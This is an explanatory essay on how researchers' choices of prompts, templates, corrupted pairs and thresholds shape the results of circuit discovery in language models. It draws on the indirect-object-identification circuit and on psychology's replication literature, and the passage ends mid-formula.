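# Researcher degrees of freedom in choosing prompts for circuit discovery

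## What is a circuit, and how do researchers find one?

In research on language models, a circuit is a small part of a model's network that carries out one task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a drink. Researchers look for circuits because a whole model is far too large to understand at once. If a few hundred connections account for a behaviour, a person can study them and try to work out the procedure they implement. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps humans can read.

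To find a circuit, researchers need a set of prompts on which the model performs the task. They write these prompts themselves, usually by filling in a few sentence templates, and they decide which prompts to drop and when to revise the set. Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices a researcher can make in collecting, analysing and reporting data. Some features of a published circuit may come from the choice of prompts rather than from the model.

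### The model as a graph

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Almost all current language models are transformers, and circuit research relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and usually an MLP block (a small network of its own), which processes each position separately. Heads and blocks all read from the residual stream and add their results to it. Those results stay there unless a later head or block removes them, so a head in layer 9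 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote.

Researchers can draw a model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, together with the input and the final logits, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that can read its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the early circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges between its nodes. There are so many because each attention head has three separate inputs (queries and keys, which determine where it reads from, and values, which determine what it copies), and each earlier component has an edge to all three. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the components and some of the edges between them.

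Researchers also choose how to define the graph. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at every token position, so the graph for GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges on prompts like those described next.

### One prompt, two runs

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and reported an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such prompts. A difference of 3.56 means that the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of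 the time.

The sentence above is the clean prompt. Researchers pair it with a corrupted prompt, an altered copy that no longer calls for the studied answer. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". This sentence doesn't rule out either Mary or John, so the model gives the two names about equal probability and the logit difference falls to roughly zero. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so any difference inside the model between the two runs has to do with the repeated name.

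Activation patching uses this contrast to test single parts of the model. An activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs on a given prompt. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, say 3.5.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save every component's activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but at one chosen edge replace the activation with the saved one from the corrupted run. For instance, head 9 in layer 9 now receives the corrupted output of head 6 in layer 8, while every other component still receives that head's normal output.
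4. Record the logit difference again. If it drops from 3.5 to 3.1, the edge was worth 0.4 on this prompt.

That last number is the edge score. A large drop in the logit difference means that the edge was pushing the model toward Mary. An edge can also push the model away from Mary, in which case corrupting it raises the logit difference.

The pair of prompts determines which components the score picks out. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Their example is a model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany". With a corrupted prompt about Joe Biden, patching finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any component that establishes that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. Likewise,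 in IOI, changing the names but keeping the pattern of repetition finds where the model represents the names, while removing the repetition, as in the example with Sally, finds the parts that respond to a name occurring twice.

Patching one edge at a time can also miss components that matter. If two heads can each supply the information that John came up twice, breaking one changes little because the other still works. Both get low scores, even though the model needs at least one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate and point out that such components are easier to find with the reverse experiment, which inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the answer. The reverse experiment fails when two components are both needed, like the inputs of an AND gate, because restoring only one has no effect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*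 (2026) calculates how much patching one site at a time can miss in an idealised setting, where the connections are affine (linear plus a constant) and effects go up to the third degree. In that setting, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of possible effects with two sites, and 71.4% with five. Patching is still the field's central tool, and nearly every method for finding circuits uses or approximates it.

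### From scores to a circuit

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small separately would take more than 32,000 runs for each prompt, and larger models have many more edges. Researchers often use one of three methods to make the search practical.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) presented ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC works backwards from the output, corrupts one edge at a time, and permanently removes the edge if corrupting it shifts the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) presented edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. EAP estimates the effect of patching from the slope, or gradient, of the performance measure on the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues refined EAP into EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated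 gradients), which averages that gradient over several blends of the clean and the corrupted prompt.

In symbols, let z be what the earlier component outputs on the clean prompt and z′ what it outputs on the corrupted one. Let g be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of the later component. EAP then estimates the change in the logit difference as

change ≈ (z′ − z) · g

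and EAP-IG uses the same expression with g averaged over the blends, of which five are usually enough. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass through the model to score all the edges for a prompt. The saving comes at a price in accuracy, because a slope at one point can mislead: if the curve happens to be flat at the clean prompt, EAP scores the edge near zero even where actually corrupting it would change the answer a good deal. On one small model Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between EAP scores and exact patching scores (R² = 0.27). EAP-IG does better here. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact ones on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried.

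Scores from a single prompt are noisy and may reflect quirks of particular names, so researchers average the scores over every pair of prompts in a dataset. Then they rank the edges and keep the top ones. Some rank by absolute value, which retains edges that push strongly against the right answer as well as those that favour it, while others keep only the helpful edges. Researchers also choose how many edges to keep. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that they usually take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces a target share of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%, on prompts set aside for testing. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% with 1 to 2% of the edges. ACDC needs no ranking because its threshold determines the circuit's size, which can be very small. For the task of completing "The war lasted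 from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found.

The best-performing method has changed since then. In 2025 Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published *MIB*, a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on four tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters. EAP-IG did best on average. Later that year, entries to a shared task built on the benchmark improved on the earlier results. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) credit the gains to averaging the scores of several methods and discarding edges whose effect was unstable across samples of the data. The basic sequence of scoring, averaging and selecting did not change.

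In practice, few researchers go through the sequence only once. Conmy and colleagues write that researchers in earlier circuit studies chose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then decided how finely to divide the model, and then did the patching. They say the researchers repeated these steps with a slightly different dataset or level of detail until the explanation satisfied them.

### Testing the circuit: faithfulness

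A set of high-scoring edges is only a candidate circuit, because the edges were scored by corrupting them one at a time and may not be able to do the task together without the rest of the model. Researchers therefore usually test the circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. They ablate activations by replacing them with zeros, averages or activations from the corrupted prompt. When they use corrupted prompts, each component receives the current run's output along edges in the circuit and the corrupted run's output along all other edges.

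Faithfulness expresses the result as a share of the full model's behaviour:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit (the model with everything ablated). Suppose the full model reaches a logit difference of 3.5 and the empty circuit 0.5. A circuit that reaches 2.9 recovers 2.4 of the 3.0-point gap between them, so its faithfulness is 0.8. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model.

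The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, although people often read it as a percentage. Models contain components that work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves these out can have a larger logit difference than the full model. With a logit difference of 4.1, the circuit in the example would score 1.2. A circuit that kept the opposing components and lost the helpful ones could fall below the empty circuit, and with a logit difference of 0.2 it would score −0.1. Scores above 1 are common in practice. Arad and colleagues report that EAP-IG circuits for IOI in Gemma-2 2B had a faithfulness of 3.20 when averaged over circuit sizes, so these circuits identify the indirect object well but match the full model poorly.

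For this reason, Mueller and colleagues separate two aims that had both been called faithfulness. Researchers should look for a high score if they want the parts that help with the task, and a score close to 1 if they want to know what the model actually does. By the second standard, the methods clearly do better than random selection. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the scores of random circuits differed from 1 by 0.75 on average over a range of sizes, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG circuits.

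Still, a faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, seemingly reasonable changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model often change the score significantly, including for the IOI circuit.

### Comparing two circuits: Jaccard overlap

The simplest way to compare circuits from two studies, or from two sets of prompts, is to count the edges they share. The Jaccard overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits have 200 edges each and share 100, they contain 300 different edges in total, so their overlap is 100/300, or about 0.33. A reported overlap can therefore look low even when the circuits share half of their edges.

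Two random sets of 200 edges, drawn from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, would share one or two edges on average, an overlap of about 0.003. Circuits for quite different tasks overlap much more than that because some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, matter for almost everything the model does. Hanna and colleagues found edge overlaps mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 for unrelated tasks in GPT-2 small, and around 0.4 for closely related ones, such as naming a capital's country and naming a country's capital.

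The measure also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. If a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside one of 400, the overlap is only 0.25. Every edge counts the same, so a disagreement over a vital connection lowers the overlap as much as one over an edge that was barely included.

### The original IOI circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 is the best-known result in this line of work, and later studies of prompt choice keep returning to it. They found it in GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards, so the circuit is now largely of historical interest. The task they studied, indirect object identification (IOI), is still in use. Mueller and colleagues include it in their benchmark for GPT-2 small and three newer models, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B.

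Wang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task in three steps. It identifies the names that have occurred (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They arrived at the parts by hand, starting from the logits and using a form of patching to trace which heads influenced the output, then which heads influenced those. The result was a set of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes match the three steps:

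- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and pass on the fact that this name has come up before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the prompt and steer the next group away from the repeated name.
- Name mover heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

Two further classes, the previous token heads and the induction heads, detect the repetition in another way. Negative name mover heads lower the model's preference for the right answer, and a circuit that omits such components can score above 1. Wang and colleagues found the seventh class unexpectedly. When they disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name mover heads, took over the copying.

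The prompts came from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from hand-made lists of 20 common words. A typical prompt is "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Each template exists in two orders. This example is in BABA order, where the names run John, Mary, John and then the answer, Mary. ABBA order swaps the first two names, giving Mary, John, John and then Mary. The templates otherwise vary little. Each joins two names with "and", repeats one of them as the giver or speaker, and ends after "to".

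The order of the names matters to this circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and that the position signal has more than twice the effect. Their ablations also depended on the templates. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names, and they computed that average separately for each template to preserve the sentence's grammar.

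On these prompts, the circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, recovering 87% of it. This is good evidence that the 26 heads can do most of the task when the MLP blocks are left on, but weaker evidence that the circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, within 0.1. Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and model did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging selection, the gap between the two reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

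Wang and colleagues then used what they had learned about the circuit to write prompts designed to make GPT-2 small fail. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they inserted a sentence that repeats the other name. For instance, in a prompt where John and Mary go to the store and John then gives something away, they put "Mary had a good day" between the two events. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, against less than 1% on the original templates. The S-inhibition heads responded to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John". None of the 15 templates could have produced this pattern, and Wang and colleagues left it out of their account of the circuit.

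## What did other sciences learn about flexible analysis?

Wang and colleagues could have written 15 other templates without breaking any rule of circuit research. This sort of freedom caused problems for psychologists in the 2010s, when many published findings failed to hold up in new experiments. Psychologists have since measured how much a researcher's choices can change a result. Only some of what they learned applies to circuits, because their problems centred on significance tests, which circuit researchers seldom run.

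A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. The researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. If there is no effect and the researcher fixed a single test in advance, the test gives a false positive 5% of the time.

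### How to get a result from nothing

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology* for choices such as whether to collect more data and which observations to exclude. Few of these choices have one right answer. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, they found that psychologists who discarded reaction times for being too fast set the limit at 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or dropped the fastest 2.5%. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher who tries several can defend whichever one gives the desired result.

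To see how much harm this does, they simulated experiments with random numbers, so that no effect existed, and analysed them as a flexible researcher might. They ran 15,000 simulations for each kind of flexibility, and each simulation started with two conditions of 20 observations each.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and test either one or their average | 9.5% |
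| Test once, then add 10 observations per condition and test again if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or look for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| All of these except the choice of conditions | 30.9% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

Every extra test is another chance of a false positive. With 14 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Even at a threshold of 0.01, the simulated researcher with all four freedoms found an effect 21.5% of the time.

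Simmons and colleagues then did the same with real people. They had students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and asked for their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles had an average age of 20.1 years, compared with 21.5 for the others (p = 0.040). The song could not have caused this difference, but the report was truthful and met the journals' standards of the time.

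The report left out a good deal, however. Simmons and colleagues ran the experiment with 34 participants but reported only 20, dropping those who heard a third song. They checked the results after about every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. They also asked many other questions, including participants' political orientation and the square root of 100, and could have used any of the answers as a control variable. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was far from significant (p = 0.33).

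"False-Positive Psychology" proposed requiring researchers to disclose all conditions, measures and exclusions. It argued that conceptual replication, a new study of the same idea with different materials, would not solve the problem, because researchers can make their choices afresh each time. A circuit researcher who confirms a finding in a second model with newly written prompts has the same freedom.

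### One analysis is enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that flexible analysis is a problem even when researchers run only one analysis, which is a common defense. Let y be the data and φ the set of choices that determine the test, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. If a researcher fixes φ in advance and calculates T(y; φ), the false-positive rate stays at 5%. Other researchers calculate the test for many values of φ and report the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither, and instead calculate one test, T(y; φ(y)), but would have made other choices if the data had been different.

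Choosing a test after looking at the data can raise the false positive rate even if the researcher runs only one test. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher has tried it on equal numbers of men and women. The apparent effect is larger among the women, so the researcher thinks of a good reason why women should respond more strongly and tests only them. If the effect had looked larger among the men, the researcher would have tested only the men. With a 5% significance threshold, the researcher gets a false positive whenever either group would have produced one, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. Running both tests and keeping the better result gives the same rate.

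Gelman and Loken discuss a study that reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. The researchers compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Another team, which published a similar study in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. The first team combined red and pink, but a difference in only one of the colours would also have fit their theory. They replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, based on earlier work. Gelman and Loken don't dispute this, but they argue that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that researchers can be guided by the data to whichever comes out significant without realising they made a choice.

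They think multiple possible comparisons would not be a huge problem if the real differences were large, the samples big and the measurements precise, but the studies they criticise had small samples and noisy measures.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Simulations show what flexibility could do, but not how much results vary among researchers who are trying to get the answer right. To measure this, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 soccer players and 3,147 referees and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

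The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found significantly higher odds for players with darker skin, and the other nine found no significant difference. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. The analysts' expertise, prior beliefs and ratings of each other's work did not readily explain the differences in their results.

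The full range makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The highest estimate, 2.93, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was too imprecise to be of much use, and only one other estimate was above 1.71. Critics have also objected that the teams weren't all answering the same question. Some looked for the overall difference in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, which requires no control variables. Others looked for discrimination, meaning that referees treat players differently when they differ only in skin tone, which requires adjusting for factors such as position.

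Fixing the question as discrimination narrowed the spread of estimates. Across 486 reasonable models of the same data, the median odds ratio was 1.28 and the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams, or about 0.18 without the two highest estimates. But the effect was significant in only 68% of the 486 models, nearly the same share as among the teams.

Brain imaging has a similar gap between estimates and yes-or-no conclusions. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), 70 teams analysed the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions, and reported whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions. No two teams used the same procedure. On average across the hypotheses, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

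The teams also submitted two kinds of brain map. An unthresholded map gives every voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) a score, and a thresholded map keeps only the voxels whose scores pass a cutoff. The thresholded maps hardly overlapped. Among voxels that at least one team had marked as active, the median similarity was between 0.00 and 0.06, depending on the hypothesis. The unthresholded maps were much more alike, with average correlations of 0.18 to 0.52 across all teams and 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest group of similar maps. *Go Figure*, an article on how neuroscientists present images, argues that researchers overwhelmingly cite the 70 teams as evidence of disagreement and neglect how well the unthresholded maps agreed. But the verdicts still varied about as much when the organisers applied the same cutoff and the same definitions of brain regions to every map, so different cutoffs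 alone don't explain the disagreement.

A circuit is much like a thresholded map, since researchers score every edge and keep the top few. Suppose two sets of prompts give edge scores that follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. If a researcher keeps the top 1% of edges from each set, the two circuits will share only a little over half of their edges, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.37. Real edge scores needn't follow a bell curve, so this is a rough guide, but two circuits can have a low overlap even when their edge scores are similar.

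The red-card and brain-imaging projects may have used unusually contentious data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) is better evidence of what is typical, because it covers a random sample of 100 studies, each reanalysed by at least five analysts. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, 24% to no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% to the opposite conclusion. Effect sizes matched less often, with 34% of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20. For experiments, 44% of estimates were within 0.05, compared with 28% for observational studies. This difference is mildly encouraging for circuit research, since patching is an experiment on the model.

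### When researchers collect new data

All these analysts worked with existing data. Results have been worse in replications, which use new data. In the best-known attempt, a 2015 project, a large group of researchers called the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology studies. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large.

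A larger successor, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers 274 claims from 164 papers. By the same criterion, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

Flexible analysis is only one possible reason for failed replications. Journals prefer positive results, so published effects tend to be too large even when the researchers had no freedom in the analysis. A replication may also differ from the original in a way that nobody thought important. For example, researchers repeating a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus must choose between Obama, the current president, and the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, presidents, or leaders in general.

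### Stimuli are a sample too

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark described a related mistake in 1973. Researchers who studied how people process words tested participants on a limited list of words. In their statistics, they treated the participants as a sample of all people, but the words as if there were no others. A significant result then meant that new people would probably respond in the same way to the same words, but the researchers drew conclusions about language in general. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni later argued that the mistake is widespread in psychology and affects tasks and experimental settings as well as stimuli.

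One remedy is to test the same claim on many sets of stimuli. *Neuroscout, a unified platform for generalizable and reproducible fMRI research* describes software for doing this with brain scans. Its developers retested well-established findings, such as the brain's responses to faces and speech, and combined the estimates from twenty studies.

Clark's problem also arises with prompts, and a standard formula shows how large it can be. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 prompts by filling 10 templates with 100 sets of names and objects each, and averages an edge score over all of them. Prompts from the same template share their syntax and most of their words, so their scores will tend to be similar. Let n be the number of prompts, m the number per template, and r the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. Then

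effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, this gives 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 30.7, or about 33. The 1,000 prompts estimate the average only as precisely as about 33 independent prompts, each from its own template.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each score has variance s², the average of 1,000 unrelated scores has variance s²/1,000. When scores within a template have correlation r, each one tends to err in the same direction as 99 others, which multiplies the variance by 1 + 99r. The margin of error grows by the square root of that factor, so here it is about 5.5 times as wide as for unrelated prompts.

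Adding more names barely raises the effective number of prompts. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts per template raises it only from 32.6 to 33.3, and it can never exceed the number of templates divided by r. Adding templates helps much more. Spreading the original total of 1,000 prompts across 100 templates, with 10 prompts each, gives an effective number of 270. By the same formula, Wang and colleagues' 100,000 IOI prompts, which came from 15 templates, would have an effective number of about 50.

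The value of 0.3 is an assumption. With r = 0.05, the original 1,000 prompts would be equivalent to 168 independent ones, and with r = 1, to 10. The correlation may also vary from edge to edge. An edge that responds to any repeated name could have similar scores in every template, while an edge that depends on the order of the names could have very different ones.

Even the corrected numbers can overstate the evidence, because the formula treats the templates as a random sample of the sentences the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The IOI templates are not a random sample, and they are so alike that they provide little evidence about sentences built in other ways. This is a problem for claims about indirect object identification in general, but not for claims about only how the model handles those 15 templates.

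### What carries over to circuits

Circuit researchers present a set of edges with a faithfulness score and rarely ask whether an effect exists at all. A random set of edges would usually score much worse, so they are unlikely to produce a circuit from nothing, as Simmons and colleagues did when they produced evidence that people had become younger. The 61% false-positive rate therefore has no direct counterpart in circuit discovery.

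Flexible choices can still inflate the score. Suppose faithfulness varies among equally sensible sets of prompts, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher who tries five sets and reports the best score will report about 0.86 on average, but can expect only 0.80 from a sixth set. The score can be inflated even if the researcher doesn't try several sets and compare them. The repeated searches that Conmy and colleagues described are close to what Gelman and Loken mean by φ(y), because each new dataset depends on the last result.

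Gelman and Loken's worry about noisy data applies only partly to circuit discovery. A researcher can fill a template with thousands of names, so the noise within each template nearly averages out. But the differences between templates remain, and a precise average over a few templates can hide them.

New data are also much easier to get. Replicating a psychology experiment means recruiting new participants, whereas a circuit researcher can write ten more templates and run the search again. This makes replication easy, but also makes it just as easy to keep searching until something works. Vaccaro makes the same point about experiments that use language models in place of human participants. Experiments on people involve many choices but are hard to repeat, while standard machine-learning benchmarks are easy to run but leave little to choose because the test sets are fixed. Experiments on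 AI agents, like circuit studies, involve many choices and are easy to repeat.

As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Running all the defensible combinations like this is called a multiverse analysis. Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

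Perhaps the greatest difference is that circuit researchers write their own data. The teams in the red-card and brain-imaging projects could exclude observations, but they couldn't write new ones. Psychologists also write their own stimuli, but Vaccaro points out that they typically finalize them before collecting data, while researchers who work with language models often refine prompts in response to the output. This can be justified, because if a template is ambiguous or the model can't do the task, there may be no circuit to find. But a revision can also remove the sentences on which a proposed circuit fails, and someone who sees only the final templates can't tell which kind of revision was made.

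## Which choices does a circuit researcher make?

A researcher makes at least eleven choices between having an idea for a task and publishing a circuit, and most of them are about prompts. Three studies illustrate these choices. Wang and colleagues studied IOI. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 makes sense. Rai and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits for IOI and three other tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Judging by these and a handful of other recent papers, researchers almost always report some of their choices and almost never report others.

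### Writing the prompts

The researcher first decides what belongs to the task. Wang and colleagues write that in all their examples one person gives an object to another. But in two of their 15 templates, two people have a long argument and one then "said to" the other, and nobody gives anything. These templates do fit a broader rule that Wang and colleagues also state, to predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. So even this well-documented task could be defined in two ways. Researchers normally describe their task in words but seldom say which sentences fall just outside it. Rai and colleagues point out that researchers don't define tasks formally and use a dataset in place of a definition.

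Researchers also choose the wording of the templates, which they usually print, at least as examples. Wang and colleagues list all 15 of theirs. The greater-than study used one main template, "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". A single template gives little evidence about other wordings, however many nouns and years fill it.

Researchers report name order less fully. Wang and colleagues say they used both ABBA and BABA prompts, but their list of templates doesn't give the share of each.

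Researchers choose the lists of words that fill the slots in a prompt template. Hanna and colleagues used FrameNet, a database of word meanings, to find the 120 nouns for their greater-than study. They print the full list, which includes "coma", "riot", "dynasty" and "kingdom". GPT-2 small gives lower probabilities to years more than 15 or 20 after the starting year, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that it has learned roughly how long such things last. If so, a list of only short events could change the model's answers. Most researchers report at least the size of their lists.

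Researchers also tend to mention that they restricted words or answers to single tokens. Wang and colleagues did this so that the words in different prompts would line up when they averaged activations. The restriction was harder to avoid in the greater-than study, because GPT-2's tokenizer turns common years such as 1700 into one token, so "17" followed by "00" doesn't normally appear in the model's input. Hanna and colleagues dropped all such years, and also the highest and lowest remaining year in each century. Rai and colleagues used only additions in which both numbers and the result are single tokens. Few researchers discuss how the restriction tends to remove rare names and numbers, because frequent strings are more likely to be single tokens.

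Nearly every paper describes its corrupted prompt, but researchers disagree about what makes a good one. Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the starting year with 01, so that a component that normally favours years after 1732 would favour years after 1701. They recommend a corrupted prompt that has its own correct answer, such as "Rome is the capital of" for "Paris is the capital of". Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that a name occurs twice, so they used three unrelated names, which leaves no correct answer. Mueller and colleagues include a fixed corrupted version of every prompt in their benchmark because, they argue, it "defines the task to a large extent".

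Papers can therefore use the same task name for different datasets. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), "greater-than" refers to prompts where only the very next year counts as the answer, and the corrupted prompt shifts the interval so that a different year comes next.

### Running the search and revising it

Once they have a set of prompts, researchers have to decide what to do with the ones the model gets wrong. Rai and colleagues leave out whole tasks, testing each model only on those it does with reasonable accuracy, and GPT-2 small appears in only two of their four. Others drop individual prompts, and how many they drop depends on what they count as wrong. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the other one on 99.3% of prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives its accuracy on IOI as 79.7%. The difference may come from the prompts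 or from the criterion, since a model can prefer Mary to John and still rank "the" above both. Researchers usually report accuracy, but they don't always make clear whether they kept the prompts the model got wrong.

Dataset size is easy to report, and most researchers report it, but they often use fewer prompts for discovery than the headline number suggests. Wang and colleagues measured the model's behaviour on 100,000 prompts but averaged their patching results over somewhat more than 200 pairs. To save computing time, Hanna and colleagues searched for the greater-than circuit with 490 prompts, then tested it on 10,000. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts for discovery and 200 for testing in each task variant, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes an IOI run with 256 prompts for discovery and 256 for testing.

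Of these choices, readers are least likely to hear about revisions to prompts. Wang and colleagues list the templates they used but not any they rejected. Vaccaro notes that dozens of earlier prompts can likewise go unreported in behavioural experiments on language models. Hanna and colleagues are more open than most about prompts that didn't work. For example, they report that GPT-2 small always repeated the starting year after "17YY is smaller than 17". But they tried these prompts after finding their circuit, and they don't describe earlier versions of the main template.

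Researchers almost always state which output metric they used, and the choice can change how well a circuit appears to perform. Hanna and colleagues evaluated their greater-than circuit with two metrics. The first, probability difference, is the total probability of all years after the starting year minus that of all other years. The circuit scored 72.7% on this metric and the full model scored 81.7%, so the circuit kept about 89% of the model's performance. The second, cutoff sharpness, is the probability of the year just after the starting year minus that of the year just before. The circuit scored 8% on this metric, higher than the full model's 6%.

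The last choice is the size of the circuit. Wang and colleagues write that they "arbitrarily" kept the eight backup name mover heads with an effect above 2%, and add that the exact selection made little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Rai and colleagues report most of their results for the top 5% of edges. Researchers nearly always report the size they chose but less often report the results a different size would have produced, and *CIRCUS* (2026) warns that they have no principled way to separate robust structure from parts that depend on the threshold.

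A specification is one complete set of such choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) divides it into eight items, including the ablation, the corruption, the metric and the size threshold. A single item, the "prompt variant", covers the task boundary, the wording, the name order and the word lists. If each of the eleven choices had only two options, there would be 2,048 specifications.

### Where the prompts enter the mathematics

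In circuit discovery, the number that decides whether an edge belongs in the circuit is an average over prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, spell out what it is an average of. Let x be a clean prompt, x′ its corrupted partner and S(e, x, x′) the score of edge e on that pair. Let D be the distribution of pairs that the researcher has in mind, meaning all the pairs that the templates, word lists and rules could produce, each with its probability. The target is then

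μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from D

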